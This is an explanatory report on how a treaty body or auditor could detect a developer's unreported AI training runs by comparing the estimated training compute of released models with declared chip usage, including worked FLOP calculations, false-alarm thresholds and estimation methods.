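# Inferring unmonitored AI training from observed model releases and reported usage

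## What a partial monitor sees and why releases matter

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for months, so most proposals for outside oversight of AI development begin with the chips. The monitor, which might be a regulator, a treaty body or an auditing firm, seldom sees all of a developer's chips. It sees some of the developer's data centers and receives the developer's account of how they were used. Like everyone else, it also sees which models the developer releases. The monitor can compare these releases with the account to look for training that the account omits.

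In a hypothetical case, a developer declares 10 million chip-hours of training over half a year at its monitored facilities, the data centers whose chips and workloads an outside party can check. It then releases a model about as strong as others that took around 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. On ordinary assumptions, 10 million hours on a common AI chip yields about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of that. The developer may have trained the model on chips the monitor does not know about, or in a monitored facility under a false label. It may also have done nothing wrong, and perhaps found a way to train with less computation or built on somebody else's model. The gap gives the monitor a reason to ask the developer about the training, but does not by itself show which explanation is correct.

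A hidden training run (one absent from the developer's reports, wherever it took place) matters because almost any limit on AI development fails if a developer can break it on chips that nobody checks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training, and verify the cap by tracking chips and checking their use. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. For example, if a developer reported a million chips, that cap would let it use 150,000 for this work, and another 150,000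 unreported chips would double the computing it used. Suspicion does damage even when nobody cheats. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint could put them at a strategic disadvantage.

### Chips, hours and operations

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers by running huge amounts of data through the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, divide a model's life into development, where training is the most computationally demanding part, and deployment, when many copies of the finished model are run. Running those copies for customers is called serving, and the computing it requires is called serving compute.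 Engineers call any running of a model "inference", whether it is for customers or inside the company. The same chips can be used for training and serving, so a monitor cannot tell from a chip count which they were used for.

The usual measure of training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating point operations). Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

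Data centers keep their records in time, though, and the unit there is the GPU-hour: one AI chip running for one hour. An hour on a new chip is worth several on an old one, so analysts convert mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. One more quantity connects hours to operations. Chips never run at their peak speed throughout a job, because they wait for data and for each other, and the share of peak speed that a workload achieves is its utilization. Then:

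FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training. At an assumed utilization of 40%, the invented developer's 10 million GPU-hours come to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and at 30% they come to 1.1 × 10^25. A 10^26 FLOP run at 40% would need about 69 million GPU-hours, or about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the missing training in the example would have needed a warehouse-scale site.

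### Correctness and completeness

A monitor with a developer's report needs to check both correctness, which is whether the facilities it knows about did what the developer says they did, and completeness, which is whether it knows about all the relevant chips. An auditor could confirm every line of a report on ten data centers and still not know about an eleventh.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy for it, builds its main verification proposal on this division. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says auditors must check that the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation, and then that there are no hidden uses beyond it. To cheat, a company has to defeat one of these checks. Lifland argues that this holds for nearly every kind of limit, including ones that don't mention compute.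 For instance, a rule that delays the internal use of new models does little if the company can run those models on machines outside the audit.

Baker and colleagues reached a similar scheme a year earlier by adapting a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks states' declarations of nuclear material. They want declarations to be "correct and complete", and they split the work into four subgoals:

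- **1A.** The declared training and serving took place as described.
- **1B.** Given an accurate description, the models, data and code obey the rules.
- **2A.** The known clusters of chips have no large undeclared uses.
- **2B.** There are no large undeclared clusters, either inside known data centers or standing on their own.

The two schemes classify an undeclared training run in a known data center differently. Baker and colleagues treat it as making the declaration incomplete (2A), while Lifland groups it with false labels, provided the auditors can see the chips in question. Lifland's boundary is more useful for explaining a surprising release, because the monitor can go back to the logs, power readings and staff if the run used known chips, but has nothing to re-examine if it used unknown ones.

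Baker and colleagues add that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational cheat will pick the one where detection is least likely. The exception they note is that small violations under several subgoals might add up to a large one, such as some unaccounted hours in declared facilities and some more in undeclared ones. A released model's strength depends on all of the training behind it, so an estimate of how much training it needed covers the total, which is an advantage over checking each facility separately. The estimate does not show where the training was done.

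Completeness is the harder of the two questions, partly because developers often rent their hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. A list of the buildings such a developer owns would therefore miss most of its computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together use probably under half of the world's AI compute. Most of the remainder has nothing to do with hidden training, but a monitor cannot assume that none of it is available to a developer.

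### A worked-out form of reporting

The most detailed proposal so far for a developer's report is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which a company regularly reports how it divides its compute and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland made the general case for it in November 2026, and a week later *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) set out how it might work.

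The company first logs every workload in a database, with its GPU-hours, chip type and time window. The entry for a research job also lists its owner, code and datasets, with links to any further jobs or AI agents it started. A serving entry also records the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and whether the material later feeds into training. It includes the transcript unless the customer's contract requires the company to retain no data. The company logs the monitoring systems and its internal use of models in a similar way.

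The company then converts the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, sorts the jobs by purpose with a mixture of AI and human classification, and estimates how much capacity stood idle. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

| Category | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | Research with any positive effect on what models can do: training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating data |
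| Serving customers | 19% | Running models for outside users |
| Serving that feeds back into training | 2% | Customer exchanges that the company trains on, directly or in paraphrase |
| Idle | 7% | Spares, downtime, new racks not yet in use |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | Monitors that look for misuse |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities |

(Dean and Larsen describe the 2% as a subset of serving, but the shares reach 100% only if it stands apart from the 19%. Elsewhere they give capabilities work as 66%, which is evidently the 64 and the 2 together.)

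They imagine a disclosure every two weeks that includes the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly sampled projects from the non-capabilities category.

For someone checking a release, the 64% is the most relevant figure, but it is an upper bound. It includes failed experiments, data generation and staff use of coding agents as well as the final training run, so training any one model can account for only part of it. Training is also hard to separate from inference. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, requires running the model many times. Dean and Larsen count those runs as internal inference, which they then divide between capabilities and safety. A monitor who looked only for jobs labeled "training" would undercount what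 went into the model.

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would work if a company were determined to beat it. Two of the attacks that worry them most are using external compute (a failure of completeness) and misclassifying capabilities work (a failure of correctness). They believe extra auditing measures could reduce the error to about 6% even under strong adversarial pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error for a company with a million H100-equivalents would be 60,000 chips, enough to complete the illustrative 10^26 run above in about seven weeks. A release could therefore still provide evidence of training that a good audit missed.

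How soon anyone could run such an audit depends on how much cheating it has to withstand. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) judges that the technical tools are not ready to deploy for a treaty that each side would have an incentive to cheat on.

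Developers have meanwhile begun to publish partial figures on their own. In September 2026 Anthropic included compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute and research done by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company's filing for a stock-market listing also breaks down its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of the money went to research and development and less than a third, by estimate, to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). This split is broadly similar to the one in the VCAD example. These figures still cannot be compared directly with a model,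 because converting them to FLOP requires a total for the weekly percentages and a price per chip-hour for the dollar amounts.

### What a release adds

Everything in a compute disclosure comes from the developer, even if an auditor tests the logs thoroughly. By contrast, a developer releases a model for commercial reasons, and anyone with an account can then measure how good it is.

This matters more when other evidence is scarce, as it usually is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that AI labs rarely share data on how their models' raw performance has improved through training. Even an outsider with good access may be unable to share what it saw. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluator METR examined internal evidence at the company. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions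 freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Rival governments and members of the public have to take the report on trust, but they can test the released model themselves.

The weakness of this evidence is that a model that is never released produces none. Baker and colleagues make this their first objection to relying on checks of public products, since those checks would miss secret influence campaigns, cyberattacks or unsafe internal research. They add that a dishonest developer might recognize the tester and show it different behavior, and that a model's behavior is a poor guide to its training history. The last point matters most here because the monitor is trying to infer training history. A strong release can raise suspicion of hidden training, but a run of weak releases, or none at all, does little to remove it.

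### Two meanings of "little usage"

Saying that a developer with a strong model "reported little usage" could mean that it declared few GPU-hours at its monitored facilities or that few people are using its product. The first meaning concerns reported usage, which is the compute a developer declares, broken down by purpose. The second concerns customer use, which would be measured in users, requests or tokens.

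Only low reported usage bears directly on where a model was trained. If the declared hours that could have gone into training are too few to produce the model, some training may be missing from the report. The number of customers is irrelevant to this comparison because a developer does most of the training before the model has any customers, and a model with ten thousand users may have taken as much training as one with a hundred million.

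As a company wins more customers, it spends more on computing to serve them. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes this at Anthropic, whose server capacity was falling behind demand. Low customer use is therefore suspicious only when a developer declares a large amount of serving compute. If a developer reports that 140,000 of its 200,000 chips are serving customers, but observable traffic would keep perhaps 40,000 busy, the other 100,000 reported as serving may be doing something else, possibly training. This mismatch would cast doubt on whether the declaration for known facilities is correct, even if the developer had released nothing new for a year.

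Some proposed rules would give companies a motive for that kind of mislabelling. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute, such as 70%, to serve external customers. A company short of customers would have to leave chips idle, cut its prices until demand appeared, or label other work as serving. Its user numbers would help an auditor distinguish these responses, but would give no information about chips at a site the auditor had never seen.

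## Comparing what a model needed with what was reported

A monitor looking for unreported training can start with a subtraction. Let R be the number of operations that went into training a released model, and let M be the largest number that the developer's reported usage could have contributed to it. Then:

shortfall = R − M

If the shortfall is positive, the developer did at least that much training elsewhere or misreported it, because training done as reported cannot exceed M.

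The size of M depends on how detailed the report is. A monitor who sees only a published breakdown, such as the one Dean and Larsen propose, has to count the whole capabilities category toward M, because any of it could have gone into the model. For a large developer, this makes M very large. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 H100-equivalents for 180 days and spends 66% of that compute on capabilities work, the share in Dean and Larsen's example. M is then about 570 million GPU-hours, while a 10^26 FLOP model needs roughly 70 million. M would cover eight such models, so a single release of that size could not produce a shortfall.

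An auditor who can read the job logs can use a much smaller M by asking the developer which jobs produced the model and counting only those. A developer that had trained the model elsewhere would then have to pass off other jobs as the model's training. If the auditor has only a published breakdown, the subtraction is mainly useful against developers that report little total compute.

Verifiers of known data centers would use a similar method, usually called compute accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a data center that keeps a registry of its chips' activities, lets a verifier check it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Unlike the release comparison, this method cannot detect the use of chips missing from the registry.

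### Conditions for a valid comparison

The subtraction only works if R and M describe the same training, so the reports must cover the whole period in which the developer trained the model. A one-week snapshot like Anthropic's is far too short, and a monitor working from disclosures published every two weeks would have to add up dozens of them. Outsiders also have trouble telling when a run began. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* describes two models with downloadable weights and gives their knowledge cutoff as June 2024. OpenAI released them in August 2025, so the main run could have fallen almost anywhere in the fourteen months between. A monitor in doubt should choose the longer window. The extra months make M too large and may let hidden training go unnoticed, but a window that is too short makes an honest developer look guilty.

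M must also include every chip the developer declared, at the right speed. This includes chips at small sites, because Scher and Thiergart expect that developers could link several sites of around 5,000 chips each for one large run. The right speed is harder to determine because it depends on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million H100-hours. At an assumed 40% utilization, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a 16-bit format and 6 × 10^24 in an 8-bit one.

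A monitor who wrongly assumed 16-bit training would halve M and might find a shortfall that does not exist. The problem grows with newer hardware. Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, according to Vladimir Nesov's comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A single conversion to H100-equivalents will therefore be wrong for some of the work those chips do.

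The categories of work in M must also match those in R. Reinforcement learning is the most likely to be left out of M, because Dean and Larsen would log much of it as internal inference. Epoch AI wrote in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025) that compute for this "reasoning training" had been growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. It expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. If half of R came from reinforcement learning and the monitor left it out of M, an honest report could fall short of R by half.

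A monitor can also make the opposite mistake and understate the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to filling in its database of AI models, puts fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column from the main training figure. The shortfall will look too small if the monitor takes R from the main column alone but compares it with an M that includes later training.

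The last condition is that the developer trained the model from scratch. Epoch AI's totals include the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer builds on. A company that downloads somebody else's model and improves it can therefore have a large R and a small M even if it reports honestly. The same is true if it builds on a model it trained before the reporting period. In either case, the monitor has to remove the inherited compute from R before subtracting M.

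Successive releases from one company may also share a pretraining run. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. One would expect this pattern if the later models reused the first model's pretraining, although similar loss does not establish that they did. A monitor who attributed a full pretraining run to each model might count the same operations three times.

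When models do not share training, the monitor should add their requirements together. Suppose a developer releases two unrelated models that each took 40 million GPU-hours, and reports 50 million GPU-hours that could have gone into either. The reported hours are enough for one model, but 30 million too few for both.

### A worked example

An H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, so at 40% utilization it does about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. The illustrative 10^26 FLOP model therefore needs about 70 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the earlier figure of 69 million, which used a rounded peak. If the developer reported 30 million hours that could have gone into the model, the shortfall is 40 million hours, or about 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which about 18,500 H100s could supply in 90 days.

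This shortfall could be mislabelled work at known sites or training at unknown ones. The report's total can sometimes narrow this down. Suppose the developer reports another 15 million hours of serving customers and nothing else, for a total of 45 million. Even if all of the serving was really training, false labels could account for at most 15 million of the missing hours. The other 25 million would have to come from chips or running time that the developer left out of the report.

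All of these figures depend on the assumed utilization. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large training runs at 30–50%. At 30%, training takes about 94 million hours and the shortfall is 64 million, while at 50% it takes 56 million and the shortfall is 26 million. The relevant utilization excludes repeated work, because chips often recompute a result instead of fetching it from memory, and this doesn't add to R.

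A monitor who wants to avoid false accusations should assume that the reported chips ran at high utilization, because they can then account for the most training. In compute accounting, the same assumption works against the developer, so a monitor running both checks cannot use the same cautious utilization in each. Baker and colleagues suggest dividing the declared operations by a high estimate of the chips' speed to find how many of the observed chip-hours the declaration explains. If the monitor assumes 50% utilization and an honest developer achieves 40%, a fifth of the developer's chip-hours will look unexplained. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend assuming a utilization that developers can achieve in practice, and perhaps helping them reach it.

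### Allowing for error

The example so far has treated R as known, but in practice outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, the model's design or its performance, and the estimate can be wrong by a large factor. A simple way to allow for this is to treat the report as exact and the estimate as log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true value. An estimate three times too high is then as likely as one three times too low. "Within a factor of k" means here that 90% of estimates fall between the true value divided by k and the true value multiplied by k.

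The monitor must also choose a false-alarm rate, how often the test would signal hidden training when there is none. The calculations here use 1%, the rate *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses for most of its tests of whether power readings reveal training in a monitored data center.

The honest developer most at risk of a false alarm is one whose report covers exactly what the model took, with nothing to spare, so that R equals M. To hold false alarms at 1% even then, the monitor should raise an alarm only when

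M / E < k^(−2.326 / 1.645) ≈ k^(−1.41)

where E is the estimate of R. On a bell curve, 1% of outcomes lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the middle and 5% lie more than 1.645 above it. The 5% point is where the estimate is k times too high, so dividing one number by the other converts k into the margin needed for a 1% rate.

If the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the threshold is 3^(−1.41), or about 21% of the estimate. In the worked example, the developer reported 30 million hours against an estimate of 70 million, which is 43%. The test would flag the report only if it were below about 15 million hours, so the gap of 40 million hours does not prove that the developer underreported. If a developer had honestly trained its model in 30 million hours, the estimate would still be 70 million or more about one time in ten.

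If the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 1.5, the threshold rises to 56%, or about 40 million hours, and the same report does trigger the alarm. If it is accurate only to within a factor of 10, the threshold drops to 4%, or less than 3 million hours.

The error in R therefore sets the smallest share of a model's training that the monitor can expect to notice. The table gives illustrative results for a 1% false-alarm rate:

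| Estimate of R is within a factor of | Alarm if reported compute is below this share of the estimate | Hidden share that sets off the alarm half the time | Hidden share that sets it off nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56% | 44% | 59% |
| 3 | 21% | 79% | 91% |
| 10 | 4% | 96% | 99.4% |
| 31 | 0.8% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

Three of these factors match the confidence levels in Epoch AI's database, where the 90% range is a factor of 3 for "Confident" estimates, 10 for "Likely" ones and 31 for "Speculative" ones. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate because the estimate rests on secondhand reports. With that much uncertainty, a monitor could raise an alarm only if the report included almost no relevant compute.

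Some of the "Confident" estimates are probably accurate to much better than a factor of 3, since that category includes models whose developers published the training compute or all the details needed to calculate it. But in those cases the monitor would be relying on the developer it suspects for R, and a developer hiding a training run has a strong incentive to understate R.

Improving the estimate helps more than accepting more false alarms. If the estimate's error is a factor of 3, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate instead of 1% raises the threshold from 21% to 33%. Keeping the rate at 1% and cutting the error to a factor of 1.5 raises the threshold to 56%.

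Power monitoring does much better, but only inside a known data center where someone has installed a meter. In simulations where the operator made no attempt to hide, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. Against the strongest disguise they tried, they still detected at least 87% using a day of readings, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. Monitoring has the advantage of new readings throughout the day, while a release provides only one model whose training compute is uncertain.

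### When the estimates are too high

The 1% false-alarm rate holds only if the estimates are centred on the truth and the monitor is realistic about their error. Anthropic recently disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is a useful test of outside estimates. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 series. He now thinks several of those models were probably below 10^26, which would make his guess at least three times too high for them.

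Nesov's estimate fell from about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute to about 25,000, a smaller revision than the one in FLOP. The two differ partly because he had assumed 8-bit training and now thinks 16-bit more likely. Each operation takes longer in 16-bit, so the same chip time yields fewer operations. A monitor comparing GPU-hours would therefore have made a smaller mistake than one comparing FLOP.

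Suppose a monitor had used the estimate of 3 × 10^26 and the developer had honestly reported the 10^26 that the model took. The reported compute would be 33% of the estimate. A monitor who allowed for an error of a factor of 3 would have raised no alarm, because 33% is above the 21% threshold. A monitor who believed the same estimate was accurate to within a factor of 1.5 would have wrongly accused the developer.

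Errors in one direction are worse than random ones because they shift the estimates for all models the same way. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. He attributes the models' low compute largely to algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more capability from each operation. Anyone who uses older models to infer compute from performance will tend to miss this progress and overestimate R.

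If estimates are on average twice the true value, the supposed 1% false-alarm rate rises to about 10% when the monitor allows for a factor of 3 error, and to nearly 70% when it allows for only a factor of 1.5. Both figures again assume that the developer reported exactly the compute its model needed. Most honest developers would report much more, because M also includes their experiments and other models. If estimates were unbiased and accurate to within a factor of 3, a developer that reported twice the compute its model needed would face a false alarm less than 0.1% of the time.

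Random error in the reported usage M matters little compared with error in the estimate of R. If M is accurate to within 10% and the estimate of R to within a factor of 3, the combined error is still almost exactly a factor of 3. Deliberate misreporting does not belong in this error term because it is part of what the monitor is trying to find.

### What a shortfall implies about hidden training

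When the conditions hold, the shortfall is a lower bound on the hidden training, because many of the hours in M will have gone into other work. In the worked example, if only 10 million of the 30 million reported hours contributed to the model, the developer hid 60 million hours of its training, not 40 million. Any unreported site may also have run other experiments or trained unreleased models, and R does not include that work.

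Error in the estimate lowers the bound further. A cautious monitor would replace R with the low end of its plausible range:

minimum hidden training = E × k^(−1.41) − M

If E is 70 million hours, M is 30 million and the error is within a factor of 1.5, this comes to about 10 million hours. The monitor's best guess would still be 40 million, but 10 million is the most it could assert with 99% confidence. If the error is within a factor of 3, the result is negative, so the monitor could not assert with that confidence that any training was hidden.

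A shortfall of zero is much weaker evidence. It means the reported chips could have trained the model, but they may have been doing something else. Suppose the developer reported 100 million hours of capabilities work and released the same 70-million-hour model. It could have trained the model entirely at an undeclared site and used the reported hours for experiments, or for a stronger model that it did not release. The subtraction would give the same result as for an honest developer.

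The test can also miss underreporting. If a developer hides exactly half of a model's training and the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the test detects the underreporting only about one time in ten.

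## Estimating the training compute of a released model

The monitor has to make its own estimate of R, the released model's training compute, because it cannot rely on the developer it suspects. The four main methods are to count operations from the model's size and training data, multiply the number of chips by their running time, infer the model's size from its price or speed, and compare its benchmark scores with those of older models. Counting operations works best for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service, so they usually have to rely on price, speed and benchmark scores, which give much larger errors.

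### What the estimate should include

The compute a model "needed" could mean the compute for the final run alone or all the compute the developer used to produce the model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the operations that trained the final version. Denain and Wu (2026) use a similar definition in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They include pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning, but exclude experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models the company never released.

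Estimates of a released model's training compute leave out most of the compute its developer spends on research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took an estimated 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. Epoch AI, which published the analysis, cited this pattern again later in the year when it introduced its data on chip users.

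The MiniMax figure is uncertain because it depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share for final runs falls to 12.2%, although this is a lower bound because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's disclosed spending seems to cover only rented computing. If the company also did research on its own machines, its true share for final runs is below 12.3%.

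The subtraction should use the narrow definition of R. A developer can skip many experiments by learning from rivals what works, but it cannot skip the final run, so using the narrow R makes the shortfall a lower bound. Failed runs count as experiments, so the narrow R excludes them too. Generated data is a borderline case because the model may have needed it, but the developer may have produced it earlier for another model or obtained it from someone else.

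The monitor can also check a report against the usual split between experiments and final runs. The illustrative 10^26 FLOP model took about 70 million H100-hours. If final runs take between 9.6% and 22.6% of a developer's R&D hours, this developer would have used between 310 million and 730 million R&D hours in total. A report of 100 million R&D hours would show no shortfall, but it would mean that 70% of those hours went into a single run. That is about three times the highest share in Denain and Wu's data, so the monitor could reasonably ask where the developer ran its experiments.

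This check is only good for raising questions, because it rests on data from three companies and a developer that copies established methods might honestly have a high share. Denain and Wu looked for this effect at the two companies behind the frontier and found it at MiniMax but not clearly at Z.ai. Their shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Spending should track GPU-hours fairly well if all the hours cost about the same, but chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during experiments because of failed jobs and debugging, so final runs take a larger share of the operations than of the money.

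### Counting operations from the model's design

When a model processes one token in training, it uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Training then requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

R ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. An invented model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers this method to chip-hours when it has enough detail, because the analyst does not have to guess the utilization.

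The formula is fairly accurate when N and D are right. Epoch AI's guide includes a layer-by-layer count of 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP for the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer design used in current language models. With the model's 213 million parameters and 7.5 billion training tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^18, which is 38% too high. Most of the excess comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which the model reads from without doing arithmetic on them. Without those parameters, the formula comes within 3% of the detailed count. The formula can also give too low an estimate, because the work of relating tokens to each other grows with the length of the text while the number of parameters stays the same.

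An analyst can make a much larger mistake with a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. N should then include only the active parameters. If the invented model had 3.2 trillion parameters and used an eighth of them for each token, putting the total into the formula would overestimate R by a factor of eight. For an open-weight model, an analyst can avoid this by reading the design from the files.

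The files do not include D, however, so the analyst has to take it from the developer or assume a typical ratio of tokens to parameters. Nesov has used both 60 and 120 tokens per active parameter in his estimates for Claude Opus models. For a model with 400 billion active parameters, those ratios give R as 5.8 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The ratio can be far higher, because developers often train a model past the most efficient point to improve its performance while keeping it small enough to serve cheaply.

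Reinforcement learning also adds to R. The model first generates attempts, which takes about 2 × N operations per token, and then learns from them, which takes the usual 6 × N. If the invented model generated and learned from 10 trillion tokens, this stage would take 8 × N × 10^13, or 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a quarter of the total for both stages.

Reinforcement learning accounts for a larger share of GPU-hours than of operations, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in their main text, but 1–10% in their appendix. At 10%, the reinforcement learning in this example would take 90 million H100-hours, while pretraining at 40% would take 67 million. Reinforcement learning would therefore use more than half of the chip time for a quarter of the operations. A monitor who converted the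 whole 1.28 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% would expect 90 million hours when the developer had used 157 million. The developer could then leave more than 60 million hours out of its report and still match the monitor's estimate.

Generating training data is inefficient in the same way. If a model with 400 billion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens for a later model to learn from, it would use 4 × 10^24 operations, only 4% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. At 10% utilization, this would still take 11 million chip-hours.

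### Multiplying chips by running time

The second method uses the conversion from GPU-hours to FLOP. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100, an older Nvidia chip with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second in the relevant format. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

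At 50% utilization the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22, so an analyst who knows the chip-hours, chip type and number format will usually be within a factor of two. Missing details can make the error larger. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training for a week on one V100 but did not say which number format they used or whether they used the chip's specialized arithmetic units. Epoch AI estimates that this makes the compute uncertain by a factor of four.

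There is little evidence on utilization. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it studied why training compute was growing, and those estimates showed a slight upward trend. The usual 30–50% range may also be wrong for some hardware. Denain and Wu put utilization in pretraining at 15–35% for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, because they assume the companies used the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips. If that range is right, an analyst who assumed 40% would overestimate the number of operations by 14–170%.

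This method cannot detect hidden training if the monitor takes the chip-hours from the developer's report, because R will then match the reported training by construction and no shortfall can appear. The monitor has to get the hours from an independent source or compare the reported hours with a count of operations.

That comparison is useful when a developer publishes a model's parameters, training tokens and chip-hours together, as DeepSeek did for V3. Suppose the developer of the invented model says that pretraining took 40 million H100-hours. Performing 9.6 × 10^25 operations in that time would require 67% utilization in a 16-bit format, well above the usual range. The developer may have left out some hours, or it may have trained in an 8-bit format, in which case the implied utilization is 34%, which is within the usual range.

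### Inferring size from price and speed

With a closed model, even N is usually secret. Outsiders can see what the developer charges per token, though, and processing a token takes about 2 × N operations. If they can guess the developer's costs and profit margin, they can work back to the size:

N ≈ price per token × (1 − gross margin) × operations per dollar ÷ 2

Suppose a developer charges $3 per million input tokens at a 60% gross margin, so serving them costs $1.20. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% utilization, a dollar buys about 7.1 × 10^17 operations, which implies that the model has about 430 billion active parameters. Assuming 60 training tokens per parameter, its training compute, R, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

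Every input except the price is a guess, and errors in N grow when the analyst converts it to R. If the analyst assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, r, then D = r × N and the formula becomes:

R ≈ 6 × r × N²

If the estimate of N is double the true value, R will be four times too high. In the example, raising the assumed utilization from 40% to 65% increases N to about 690 billion and R to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 2.5 times the original figure.

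Nesov's revision of his Claude estimate shows the same effect. He had thought that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives the 3 × 10^26 FLOP he had guessed. After Anthropic's disclosure, he suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimated size fell by less than a third, but the estimated compute fell by three quarters. To make the smaller model fit the likely profit margin, Nesov also had to lower his assumed serving utilization from 0.6–0.7 to perhaps 0.4. His original assumptions had also fit the price, so he could not have detected the error from the price.

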